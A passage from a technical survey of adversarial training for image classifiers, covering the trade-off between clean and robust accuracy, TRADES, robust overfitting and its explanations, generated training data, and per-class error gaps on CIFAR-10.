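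Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$. Moving each weak feature by 0.06 against the label shifts its mean from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which gives it the distribution it has in the other class. The average of the weak features then has the right sign 0.13% of the time. The first feature can only move from 1 to 0.94, so it keeps its sign, and a classifier that uses it alone has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

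A robust linear classifier has to drop the weak features. If it gives one of them a positive weight $w$, the attack changes that feature's average contribution to the correct answer from $w\eta$ to $w(\eta - \varepsilon) = -w\eta$. Any positive weight hurts on average and adds noise, so the best weight is zero. As a rule of thumb, a feature helps a robust linear classifier only if $\mathbb{E}[y x_i]$, its average agreement with the label, is at least $\varepsilon$. That average is 0.9 for the first feature and 0.03 for the weak ones. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, sets the weak features' weights to zero.

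More complicated classifiers face the same trade-off. Consider inputs on which the first feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. Without an attack, these make up 5% of inputs, and the first feature is almost always wrong on them. Under attack, 95% of inputs look like this, and the first feature is right on them. No classifier can distinguish the two situations. If a classifier follows the weak features in a share $q$ of such conflicts, its clean accuracy is about $0.95 + 0.05q$ and its robust accuracy about $0.95(1-q)$. Each point of clean accuracy above 95% therefore lowers robust accuracy by 19 points. Under the general theorem, any classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most $\frac{p}{1-p}\delta$, which is 76% at a clean accuracy of 96% and 19% at 99%. More data cannot help, because the bound applies even when the distribution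 is known exactly.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in linear classifiers that separate handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave weight to pixels almost uncorrelated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold. They then trained ordinary classifiers on only the most strongly correlated pixels. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the model predicts.

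The evidence from deep networks is less direct. In PGD-trained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels follows edges and other visible shapes, and large attacks produce images that look like another class. In ordinary networks, both look like noise. This fits the idea that PGD training discards weak features, but it doesn't show that the discarded features account for the lost accuracy. Later researchers adapted the model to classes of unequal difficulty.

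### TRADES: clean error plus boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, designed a training method, TRADES, that lets the user choose how much clean accuracy to give up. It starts from a division of robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The first part, $R_{\text{nat}}$, is clean error. The second, boundary error, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that an allowed perturbation can push across its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' wide network had a robust error of 54.2%, made up of 12.7% clean error and 41.5% boundary error.

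Reducing either clean error or boundary error can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between two classes in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that gets every stripe right has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push the input into a neighbouring stripe. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has a clean error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

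TRADES has a term in its loss for each part:

$$\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[L(f_\theta(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x), f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

$f_\theta(x)$ is the network's list of class probabilities. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second measures how far an attack can move the prediction away from the clean prediction, and $\beta$ sets its weight. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$.) PGD finds the perturbation here too, but it must start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the two predictions are identical and the gradient is zero.

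PGD training compares the prediction on the attacked image with the correct label, whereas the TRADES penalty compares it with the prediction on the clean image. If the network mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog, PGD training pushes the prediction on the attacked copy towards "cat", while the TRADES penalty pushes it towards "dog". Only the first term of the TRADES loss works to correct the mistake. Because the penalty does not use labels, researchers can also apply it to unlabelled images.

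Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network at two values of $\beta$ and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. The same kind of network had 95.29% clean accuracy after ordinary training.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean error (%) | Boundary error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 11.36 | 39.50 |
| 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 15.08 | 28.31 |

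Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 added 3.7 points of clean error and removed 11.2 points of boundary error, for a net gain of 7.5 points in robust accuracy. An attack with 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points at both values of $\beta$.

As $\beta$ grows, each point of clean accuracy given up brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. On a smaller network, ResNet-18, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and increased robust accuracy by 18.2. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and increased robust accuracy by only 6.0. In the striped example, a very large $\beta$ leads to the classifier that always gives the same answer. On real images, a larger $\beta$ also affects some classes more than others.

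### The dispute over whether the cost is unavoidable

In the feature model and the striped example, the cost comes from the data, so unlimited training images and an unlimited network would not remove it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a transformer trained on many two-class problems. In each problem, the two classes follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance $\Sigma$, up to a rotation. The best weights are $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ for clean inputs and $(\Sigma + \tau I)^{-1}\mu$ against an ℓ2 attack, where $\tau$ increases with the attack budget.

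For example, suppose two features have means 1 and 0.2 and variances 1 and 0.01. The second feature has a small mean but very little noise, so the best clean classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. This classifier has a clean accuracy of 98.7%, but an ℓ2 attack of size 0.54 reduces its accuracy to 0.5%. At that budget $\tau$ is 1, and the best robust classifier gives the second feature only 0.4 times the weight of the first. It has a clean accuracy of 86.0% and a robust accuracy of 69.2%. If the two variances were equal, both sets of weights would point in the same direction and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

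These results apply to photographs only if an allowed perturbation can make one class resemble another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that it cannot. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance was 0.212, almost seven times the usual perturbation budget of 0.031, and the smallest from a test image to a training image of another class was 0.220.

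If whole classes are this far apart, an accurate and robust classifier must exist. One such classifier finds the image nearest to the input, among all possible images of every class, and predicts that image's class. An attacked image of a cat is at most 0.031 from some cat image and at least 0.181 from any image of another class, so this classifier always labels it correctly. The classes in the feature model are not separated, because its normal distributions overlap. Its theorem also applies only when the budget is at least $2\eta$, the distance between a weak feature's means in the two classes.

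The argument is weakest where it generalizes from sampled images to whole classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the images in the dataset, and that the full distributions could be closer together. Two unrelated photographs usually differ a lot in at least one pixel even when both show cats, so a large distance between samples is weak evidence that the classes are well separated. Constructing the ideal classifier would also require every possible image of every class, which no training set can supply.

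Critics of the view that this cost is unavoidable also note that people seem to classify photographs accurately and are not fooled by changes this small. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people were also not perfect on attacked images, because some of the images no longer looked like their original label.

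If a robust and accurate classifier does exist, one possible reason training fails to find it is a shortage of data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) proves that the drop in clean accuracy disappears with unlimited data if the correct answer never changes within the perturbation budget. The best clean classifier then gives the same answers on attacked inputs, so its robust loss equals its clean loss. Every other classifier has a robust loss at least as large as its clean loss, which is no lower than the best classifier's, so the best clean classifier also minimises robust loss.

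When data is limited, adding correctly labelled examples can increase a model's error. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show this with linear regression in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Suppose the true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the only training input is $(0,0,1)$, with target 1. Many weights fit this example, and the smallest are $(0,0,1)$. Then add a second input, $(1,1,0)$, with its correct target, 1. The smallest weights that fit both are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first input coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples, which can likewise improve the fit in some directions while worsening it in others that contribute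 more to the error.

On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that PGD training reduced clean accuracy by less as they added labelled images. This seems to conflict with the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that PGD training helped clean accuracy when data was limited but hurt it as data increased. The two results can both hold if the loss in accuracy first grows with more data and then shrinks. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that this happens in a simple model.

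They also tested a remedy called robust self-training. An ordinary network labels 500,000 unlabelled images, and a second network is then trained with PGD on these and the original images. Clean accuracy rose from 87.3% to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. However, an ordinary network that also used the extra images reached 96.4% clean accuracy, so the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and PGD-trained networks shrank by less than half, from 7.9 points to 4.6.

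Another possible explanation for the trade-off is that the classifiers are too simple. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity*, gives an example with $n$ coordinates, each equal to the label $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum averages 800 in the correct direction with a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is almost always correct. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ½ can move the sum by 20,000. Every linear classifier is vulnerable in this problem, and those that add up more coordinates are more accurate but easier to attack. Rounding each coordinate to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding removes the perturbation entirely, so a slightly more complex classifier has no trade-off.

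The extra complexity can be far greater than a rounding step. In Nakkiran's other example, computing the label takes exponential time, but one number in the input reveals it. An ordinary classifier can read that number, but a robust classifier has to do the whole computation because an attacker can erase the number.

Wider networks did lose less clean accuracy in Mądry and colleagues' experiments. But Raghunathan and colleagues object that deep networks are flexible enough to fit even random labels. Yang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the main difficulty is generalising to new images. Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% under attack, but on test images these figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The results weaken Nakkiran's explanation but don't rule it out, because a network can memorise its training images without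 being able to represent the right function for all images.

Yang and colleagues tried to improve generalisation with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with $\beta = 3$ from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. Ordinary training with dropout reached 96.66% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by only 0.9 points, to 86.43%, compared with 93.87% for ordinary training. Dropout therefore closed much of the gap in clean accuracy on SVHN but little of it on CIFAR-10.

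Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the training objective. PGD training compares the prediction at every point within the budget with the label of the original image. Suppose the true probability of "cat" is 0.5 for a blurry image and varies between 0.3 and 0.7 among its allowed perturbations. A network that reports these true probabilities incurs a penalty, because the objective compares 0.3 and 0.7 with 0.5. The objective therefore favours predictions that are too uniform. Pang and colleagues' alternative, called SCORE, compares the prediction at each perturbed image with the true probabilities at that same image:

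$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x'\in B(x)} D\big(p(y|x'),\, p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right].$$

Here $B(x)$ is the set of allowed images around $x$, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $p$ and $p_\theta$ are the true and predicted probabilities. A network whose predicted probabilities match the true ones everywhere now has zero loss, so the best clean classifier is also the best robust one.

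Nobody knows the true class probabilities for photographs, so Pang and colleagues train on an approximation. They prove that if $D$ is a proper distance, SCORE differs from the usual robust loss by at most a constant $C$, the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. They can therefore minimise the usual loss, with a distance-based measure replacing the standard one. But pushing that loss below $C$ makes the predictions too uniform. In a one-dimensional example, SCORE began to rise once the usual loss fell below about 0.12, the value of $C$. How much this explains on CIFAR-10 depends on how often the true probabilities change within 8/255, which is also what the two sides mainly disagree about.

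### Evidence from 2026

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, October 2026) proves a limit on how far adversarial training can move the decision boundary. It considers two classes and allows the classifier to be any division of the input space. The optimal clean classifier, or Bayes classifier, picks the more probable class at each point, while an optimal adversarial classifier minimises worst-case error. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two classifiers' class regions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ if it is smooth. The proof assumes that the difference between the class densities grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Because the classes are almost equally likely near the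 boundary, a small shift there reduces clean accuracy only slightly.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$. For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.031, this factor is 0.999, so the bound hardly improves as the budget shrinks. In the new bounds, $d$ affects the constants but not the exponents. In the smooth case the constant is typically proportional to $d$, so the result may still allow a large shift at the usual budget. The version for finite data requires at least about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$ training examples, a number with almost 7,000 digits for CIFAR-10.

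Morris and colleagues describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but its main theorem covers every classifier. The two results are compatible for other reasons. Morris and colleagues assume that the data have a smooth density, which the data in the feature model lack because the first feature takes only two values. Their bound is also most informative when the attacker's budget is small compared with the structure of the data, but the budget in the feature model is large enough to move every weak feature to the other class's mean.

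An experiment from April 2026 suggests that PGD training loses some clean accuracy for almost no gain in robustness. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the correctly classified images near the decision boundary, defined as those an attack could break with only a tenth of the usual budget. Reducing the perturbations on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the remaining images made the network much less robust.

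Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the input and the network's internal representation. They argue that the representation should shift gradually as a perturbation grows, as long as the predicted label stays the same. Their method uses a fixed, smaller perturbation for images near the boundary. It also attacks two altered copies of an image, blends the results, and penalizes the network when its prediction on the blend differs from the same blend of its predictions on the unattacked copies. They report a better trade-off than four standard methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The experiment on boundary images directly supports using the smaller perturbation, but it is less clear evidence for their explanation about internal representations.

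Large-scale pretraining has not removed the loss of clean accuracy either. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) reports 85.04% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.60% accuracy under 20-step PGD for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then adversarially trained.

Bunzel uses a clean accuracy of 99.44% as the reference for ordinary training on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues' record network reaches 93.68%, which means it misclassifies about 11 times as many clean images. Some of that difference comes from the choice of network, so Bunzel also compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture, and still found a substantial loss of clean accuracy.

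## Robust overfitting: the 2020 experiments

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that during PGD training, robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through and then falls, while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. They called this robust overfitting. In ordinary training of image classifiers, test accuracy usually stays the same or improves slightly with further training, even after the network fits every training image.

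### The learning curve

The main experiment trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), using a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its lowest point, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training.

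Clean error fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the problem was not visible in clean accuracy alone. Boundary error, the other part of robust error, rose from 29.3% to 38.0%. Trading robustness for clean accuracy cannot explain much of this rise, since clean accuracy improved by only half a point while robust accuracy fell by eight.

Rice and colleagues found the same pattern on three other datasets and for both norms. The second-to-last column is an average over the final five epochs.

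| Dataset | Norm and budget | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |
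| ImageNet | ℓ2, 76/255 | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 |

The ImageNet rows are the least reliable. The researchers produced them by continuing to train networks that another group had released. Clean error rose too, from 37.0% to 50.5% in the ℓ∞ case, and the final ℓ∞ robust error had a standard deviation of almost nine points across five epochs. The paper also gives the ℓ2 budget for ImageNet as 76/255 in one place, 128/255 in another and 3 in a third.

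On SVHN, overfitting began before the learning rate dropped, and in the ℓ2 case it began after only nine epochs. SVHN training started at a learning rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reached only at epoch 100. A small learning rate therefore seems to matter more than the drop itself.

### Early stopping and the comparison with TRADES

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one. This was enough to overturn a well-known comparison between TRADES and the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues had reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES and 54.2% for the wide network, and researchers generally credited the difference to TRADES's new loss function.

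Rice and colleagues ran the public TRADES code on a full 200-epoch schedule. Robust error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. They then tested the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, with the same architecture and the same 20-step attack. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than the published TRADES result. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, the best checkpoints had robust errors of 43.2% for PGD training and 45.0% for TRADES. PGD training also had the lower clean error, 13.9% against 15.9%.

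The TRADES code already used early stopping. It trained for 76 epochs, one epoch past the first learning-rate drop, and in the rerun the best checkpoint came right after that drop. The original comparison was therefore between a TRADES network near its peak and a PGD-trained network that had probably passed its own. Rice and colleagues conclude that early stopping can match the gains of virtually all recent refinements of PGD training, though they examined only TRADES closely.

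The researchers chose the best checkpoint by its error on the test images, and the lowest of 200 noisy measurements is probably low partly by luck. To check how much this mattered, they held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and used only those to choose a checkpoint for a smaller network, ResNet-18. Its robust test error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. This 0.2-point difference is tiny next to a drop of eight points. However, the held-out set has only about 100 images from each class, so it is a poor guide to the accuracy of any single class.

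### What else they tried

The best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 came just after a sudden drop in the learning rate, so Rice and colleagues tried other schedules to see whether a gentler one would help. They lowered the rate in many small steps, linearly, and along a cosine curve, and also tried raising it before lowering it. The learning curves became smoother, but every network still overfitted, and every best checkpoint was worse than with the sudden drop. Tuning the original schedule so that the rate dropped to 0.006 instead of 0.01 reduced the best robust error slightly, from 46.7% to 46.0%.

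Making the network larger reduced robust error but didn't stop the overfitting. Doubling the width of the main network lowered its best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and its final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, leaving a gap of 7.0 points between best and final. In ordinary training, test error can rise and then fall again as networks grow. Researchers often cite this pattern, called double descent, to explain why huge networks generalise well. Robust error also followed this pattern as width increased, but longer training made it worse at every width. This difference is odd because larger networks and longer training both allow more complicated functions to be fitted.

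The remaining experiments used standard remedies for overfitting. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values or squares to the loss. Cutout hides a random square of each training image, and mixup blends pairs of images along with their labels. The last method was robust self-training with 500,000 extra unlabelled images, which Raghunathan and colleagues also tested. All the results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each with the best setting the researchers found.

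| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 46.7 | 46.9 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 40.2 | 47.1 |

(For the ℓ2 penalty, the paper's appendix has a final error of 51.4%.)

Weak penalties did not stop the overfitting, and strong ones stopped it only by preventing the network from fitting even the training images, so that training and test errors were similar but both high. Cutout had the same problem. Mixup mostly prevented the late rise in error, but its final checkpoint was still worse than early stopping, and its clean error was 23.3%, compared with 18.2% for early stopping.

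Extra training images were the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping, and only when combined with it. With the extra images, robust test error no longer climbed steadily, but it varied by almost ten points from epoch to epoch even after training error had levelled off. The average over the last five epochs was therefore no better than early stopping alone, while the best checkpoint was 6.5 points better. The other remedies probably helped less because the network still trained on the same 50,000 images, or altered copies of them, until it could memorise them.

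### Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure

Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden failure of single-step training that leaves a network able to resist only the weak attack it trained on. Running PGD on a few training images is enough to detect it. Detecting robust overfitting requires new images, because the network resists the attack on its training images but fails against the same attack on new ones.

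Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues trained with FGSM for 200 epochs, a step size of 10/255 eventually led to catastrophic overfitting. A step size of 7/255 avoided it, but robust error still rose from 53.7% at the best checkpoint to 59.8% at the end. A 50-epoch run with a different learning-rate schedule finished at 53.2% because it ended before the rise began.

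Catastrophic overfitting remains a practical problem. According to *SORA* (2026), many supposedly fast training methods need time-consuming tuning to avoid it, and published training times exclude that tuning. Catastrophic and robust overfitting may still have something in common. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that in both, as in ordinary overfitting, networks memorise particular training patterns too strongly.

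### Fitting the hardest images

Rice and colleagues described robust overfitting without explaining it. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that it happens when the network starts to fit the hardest training images. They rank images by their average loss under attack across all training epochs. An image's score is the share of the training set with a higher average loss, so it is near 0 for the hardest images and near 1 for the easiest. Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or mislabeled.

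One experiment used PGD to train ResNet-18 on three sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images: the easiest, the hardest and a random selection. Robust test error rose late in training on the random set but not on the easiest set. On the hardest set, training failed and overfitting was more severe. Each set had 1,000 images per class, so differences in difficulty between classes cannot explain the result. Ordinary training on the same kind of hard subset still produced a reasonably accurate classifier, which suggests that hard images are a special problem for adversarial training.

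Liu and colleagues also trained on the full dataset and tracked the loss on images grouped by difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the loss on the hardest groups fell fastest, just as robust test error was rising. The timing fits their explanation, though many other things also change late in training. With early stopping, adding progressively harder images to the training set improved the network, so simply discarding hard images would be a mistake.

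Their theory covers a linear classifier on two classes with means $+r_k\eta$ and $-r_k\eta$, where $\eta$ is a direction of length 1 and the noise has variance 1. Images come from several groups, and a larger $r_k$ means an easier group. If the classifier trains only on group $l$, its robust error against an ℓ2 attack of size $\varepsilon$ is

$$R(r_l,\varepsilon)=\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big).$$

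Here $p_k$ is the share of test images in group $k$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The factor $g(r_l)$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction the classifier learned and the correct one. It increases with $r_l$, so easy training images lead to a better direction.

For example, suppose half the images have $r=1$ and half have $r=3$, and that training on the hard half gives $g=0.6$ while training on the easy half gives $g=0.9$. The errors are 15.5% and 9.4% without an attack, and 43.4% and 29.2% with $\varepsilon=1$, so the gap grows from 6 points to 14. The same flaw in the learned direction adds more error under attack, at least until the attack is so strong that both classifiers fail on nearly everything. The formula compares finished classifiers, so it does not by itself produce a learning curve that falls and then rises.

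Liu and colleagues estimated upper limits on the Lipschitz constant of deep networks, which measures how quickly the output can change as the input changes. At 8/255, the estimate was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest. They point out that methods which reduce robust overfitting tend to make networks fit hard images less closely. One gives those images smaller perturbation budgets, and another replaces their labels with targets closer to the network's own predictions. When they gave hard images less weight in a fast training method, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 44.48% to 46.15%.

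*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for squared loss, wrong and ambiguous labels alone can force a gap between training and test robustness. Suppose label noise makes an average error of 0.25 unavoidable on new data, but a model reaches 0.04 on its training data. If perturbations within the budget can change the model's output by at most 0.1, its worst-case training error is at most $(\sqrt{0.04}+0.1)^2=0.09$. Its robust error on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. The result applies to any model that fits its labels too well, but it doesn't establish when in training that happens.

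### Memorised noise

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) finds that a network mostly memorises the images it cannot classify robustly, and two theoretical papers explain how this could happen.

Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, add a lookup table to an ordinary, non-robust classifier. The table returns the stored label whenever an input lies within the perturbation budget of a training image. The combined classifier is perfectly robust on the training set and accurate on clean test images, but attacks on new images succeed as often as before. For $N$ training images with $D$ values each, the table needs only about $ND$ extra weights, whereas a classifier that is robust on new images can need a number of weights that grows exponentially with $D$ in the worst case. Memorising may therefore be the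 easier solution for a network to reach.

In their second model, training arrives at such a solution. Each image consists of patches. One patch contains a signal of length $\alpha$ pointing in the direction of the correct class, and the rest contain random noise. During training, the attacker may alter only the signal patch, by slightly less than $\alpha$. If the network cubes its response to each patch, and the attack reduces the signal's length from 10 to 1, the response to the signal falls to a thousandth of its original size.

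Training then goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean images.
2. Learning of the signal almost stops, because attacked images contain too little of it to have much effect on the weights.
3. The network fits the attacked training images by memorising their noise.

New images have different noise, so the memorised patterns don't help with them. In a simulation with 20 training images, the network reached 100% robust accuracy on the training set but only 17.5% on the test set, where its clean accuracy was 98.5%. The simulation is weaker evidence than it looks, because its attack budget equals the length of the signal. An attacker can therefore erase the signal, and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy.

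Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace the memorising to a small part of the training set. For each of several architectures, they trained 60 networks, using six adversarial methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluated every network at its best checkpoint. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The number was 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a smaller network, and 1,559 for a wide residual network. They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. Liu and colleagues found that an image's difficulty hardly depends on the architecture, but their score only ranks images. Both findings can hold if the ranking stays much the same across architectures and larger networks learn more of the harder images.

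The model behind this account has two robust signals, and the network can represent only one of them. Once the network has learned that signal, images that contain it have high scores and barely affect the weights. At a score of 5, for instance, the gradient of the logistic loss is 0.007. An image with the other signal still has a score near 0 and a gradient of 0.5, about 75 times as large. The network can respond only to the noise in that image, so the weights grow in the direction of the noise.

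This memorisation harms images the network had already learned to classify. An attacker can add the memorised noise pattern to a new image, with its sign chosen to favour the wrong class, and overpower the real signal. Lee and Chung prove that robust test error tends to zero if the training set has no unlearnable images, but ends up at about one half or more if it has even a handful. In their account, the network learns the signal first and memorises the noise later, which can explain why robust accuracy peaks and then falls.

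The proof depends on Li and Li's restriction that training attacks alter only the signal patch, whereas real PGD training perturbs every pixel. Lee and Chung regard the restricted setting as an idealised case in which training should have been easier. But the restriction also means that training never penalises sensitivity to noise, which the test attack exploits.

Their experiments on photographs do not have this limitation. They built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. As the share grew, PGD training on ResNet-18 overfitted more. They also tested distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities of an already trained "teacher" network instead of from fixed labels. They compared two teachers, one confident about the unlearnable images and one uncertain. Averaged over five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from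 its peak to the end of training by 7.23 points with the confident teacher and by 0.53 points with the uncertain one. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 40.68% and 50.59%, respectively. The two teachers also differed in other ways, but across a larger collection of teachers, greater uncertainty about these images was also associated with more robust students.

### Generated training data

If memorisation causes robust overfitting, a training set too large to memorise should prevent it. Wang, Pang and colleagues tested this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), using images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures in a series of small steps. They trained a wide residual network for 400 epochs with the TRADES loss at 8/255 and varied only the number of generated images. The accuracies below were measured under a 40-step PGD attack.

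| Generated images | Best epoch | Best robust accuracy (%) | Last robust accuracy (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.66 | 46.47 | 9.19 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 56.96 | 50.02 | 6.94 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.85 | 54.95 | 4.90 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.69 | 60.32 | 1.37 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.85 | 63.69 | 0.16 |
| 1 million | 394 | 64.67 | 64.50 | 0.17 |
| 50 million | 395 | 65.35 | 65.23 | 0.12 |

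With 500,000 or more generated images, the drop almost disappears, and early stopping makes hardly any difference. Training took no longer, because an epoch always meant 50,000 images, typically 15,000 real and 35,000 generated. Adding 500,000 generated images reduced the number of times the network saw each real image from 400 to 120, and it saw each generated image about 28 times. Accuracy on the training images fell as the dataset grew, as one would expect if the network could no longer memorise them.

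The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images, so the benefit did not require photographs from outside the dataset. It also did not depend on leaving out hard images. For sets of up to a million, Wang and colleagues kept only the fifth of the generated images that an ordinary classifier scored highest, but they used the larger sets unfiltered and saw no overfitting there either. Image quality did matter. When the generator took five steps per image instead of 20, the images resembled real ones much less closely, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.35% to 57.78%.

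With enough generated data, longer training also improves robustness again. With 20 million generated images, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised the last checkpoint's accuracy under AutoAttack from 63.84% to 67.30%. Without generated images, the last checkpoint's accuracy stayed at about 45% when training was extended from 400 to 800 epochs, and the best checkpoint still came before epoch 90.

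## The gap between classes on CIFAR-10 and other datasets

The experiments on robust overfitting, like those of 2017, reported a single accuracy for all classes. In 2020 and 2021, three groups measured accuracy on each class separately and found large gaps. They agreed on which classes were weak but disagreed about whether adversarial training creates the gaps or enlarges gaps that ordinary networks already have.

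### Error by class before and after PGD training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained a PreAct-ResNet18, a small residual network, once with ordinary training and once with PGD at a budget of 8/255. They then attacked both versions with 20-step PGD at the same budget. The table shows the two classes with the highest clean error and the two with the lowest after ordinary training.

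| Class | Clean error, ordinary training (%) | Clean error, PGD training (%) | Robust error, ordinary training (%) | Robust error, PGD training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 100 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 100 | 66.4 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 100 | 34.3 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 100 | 40.8 |

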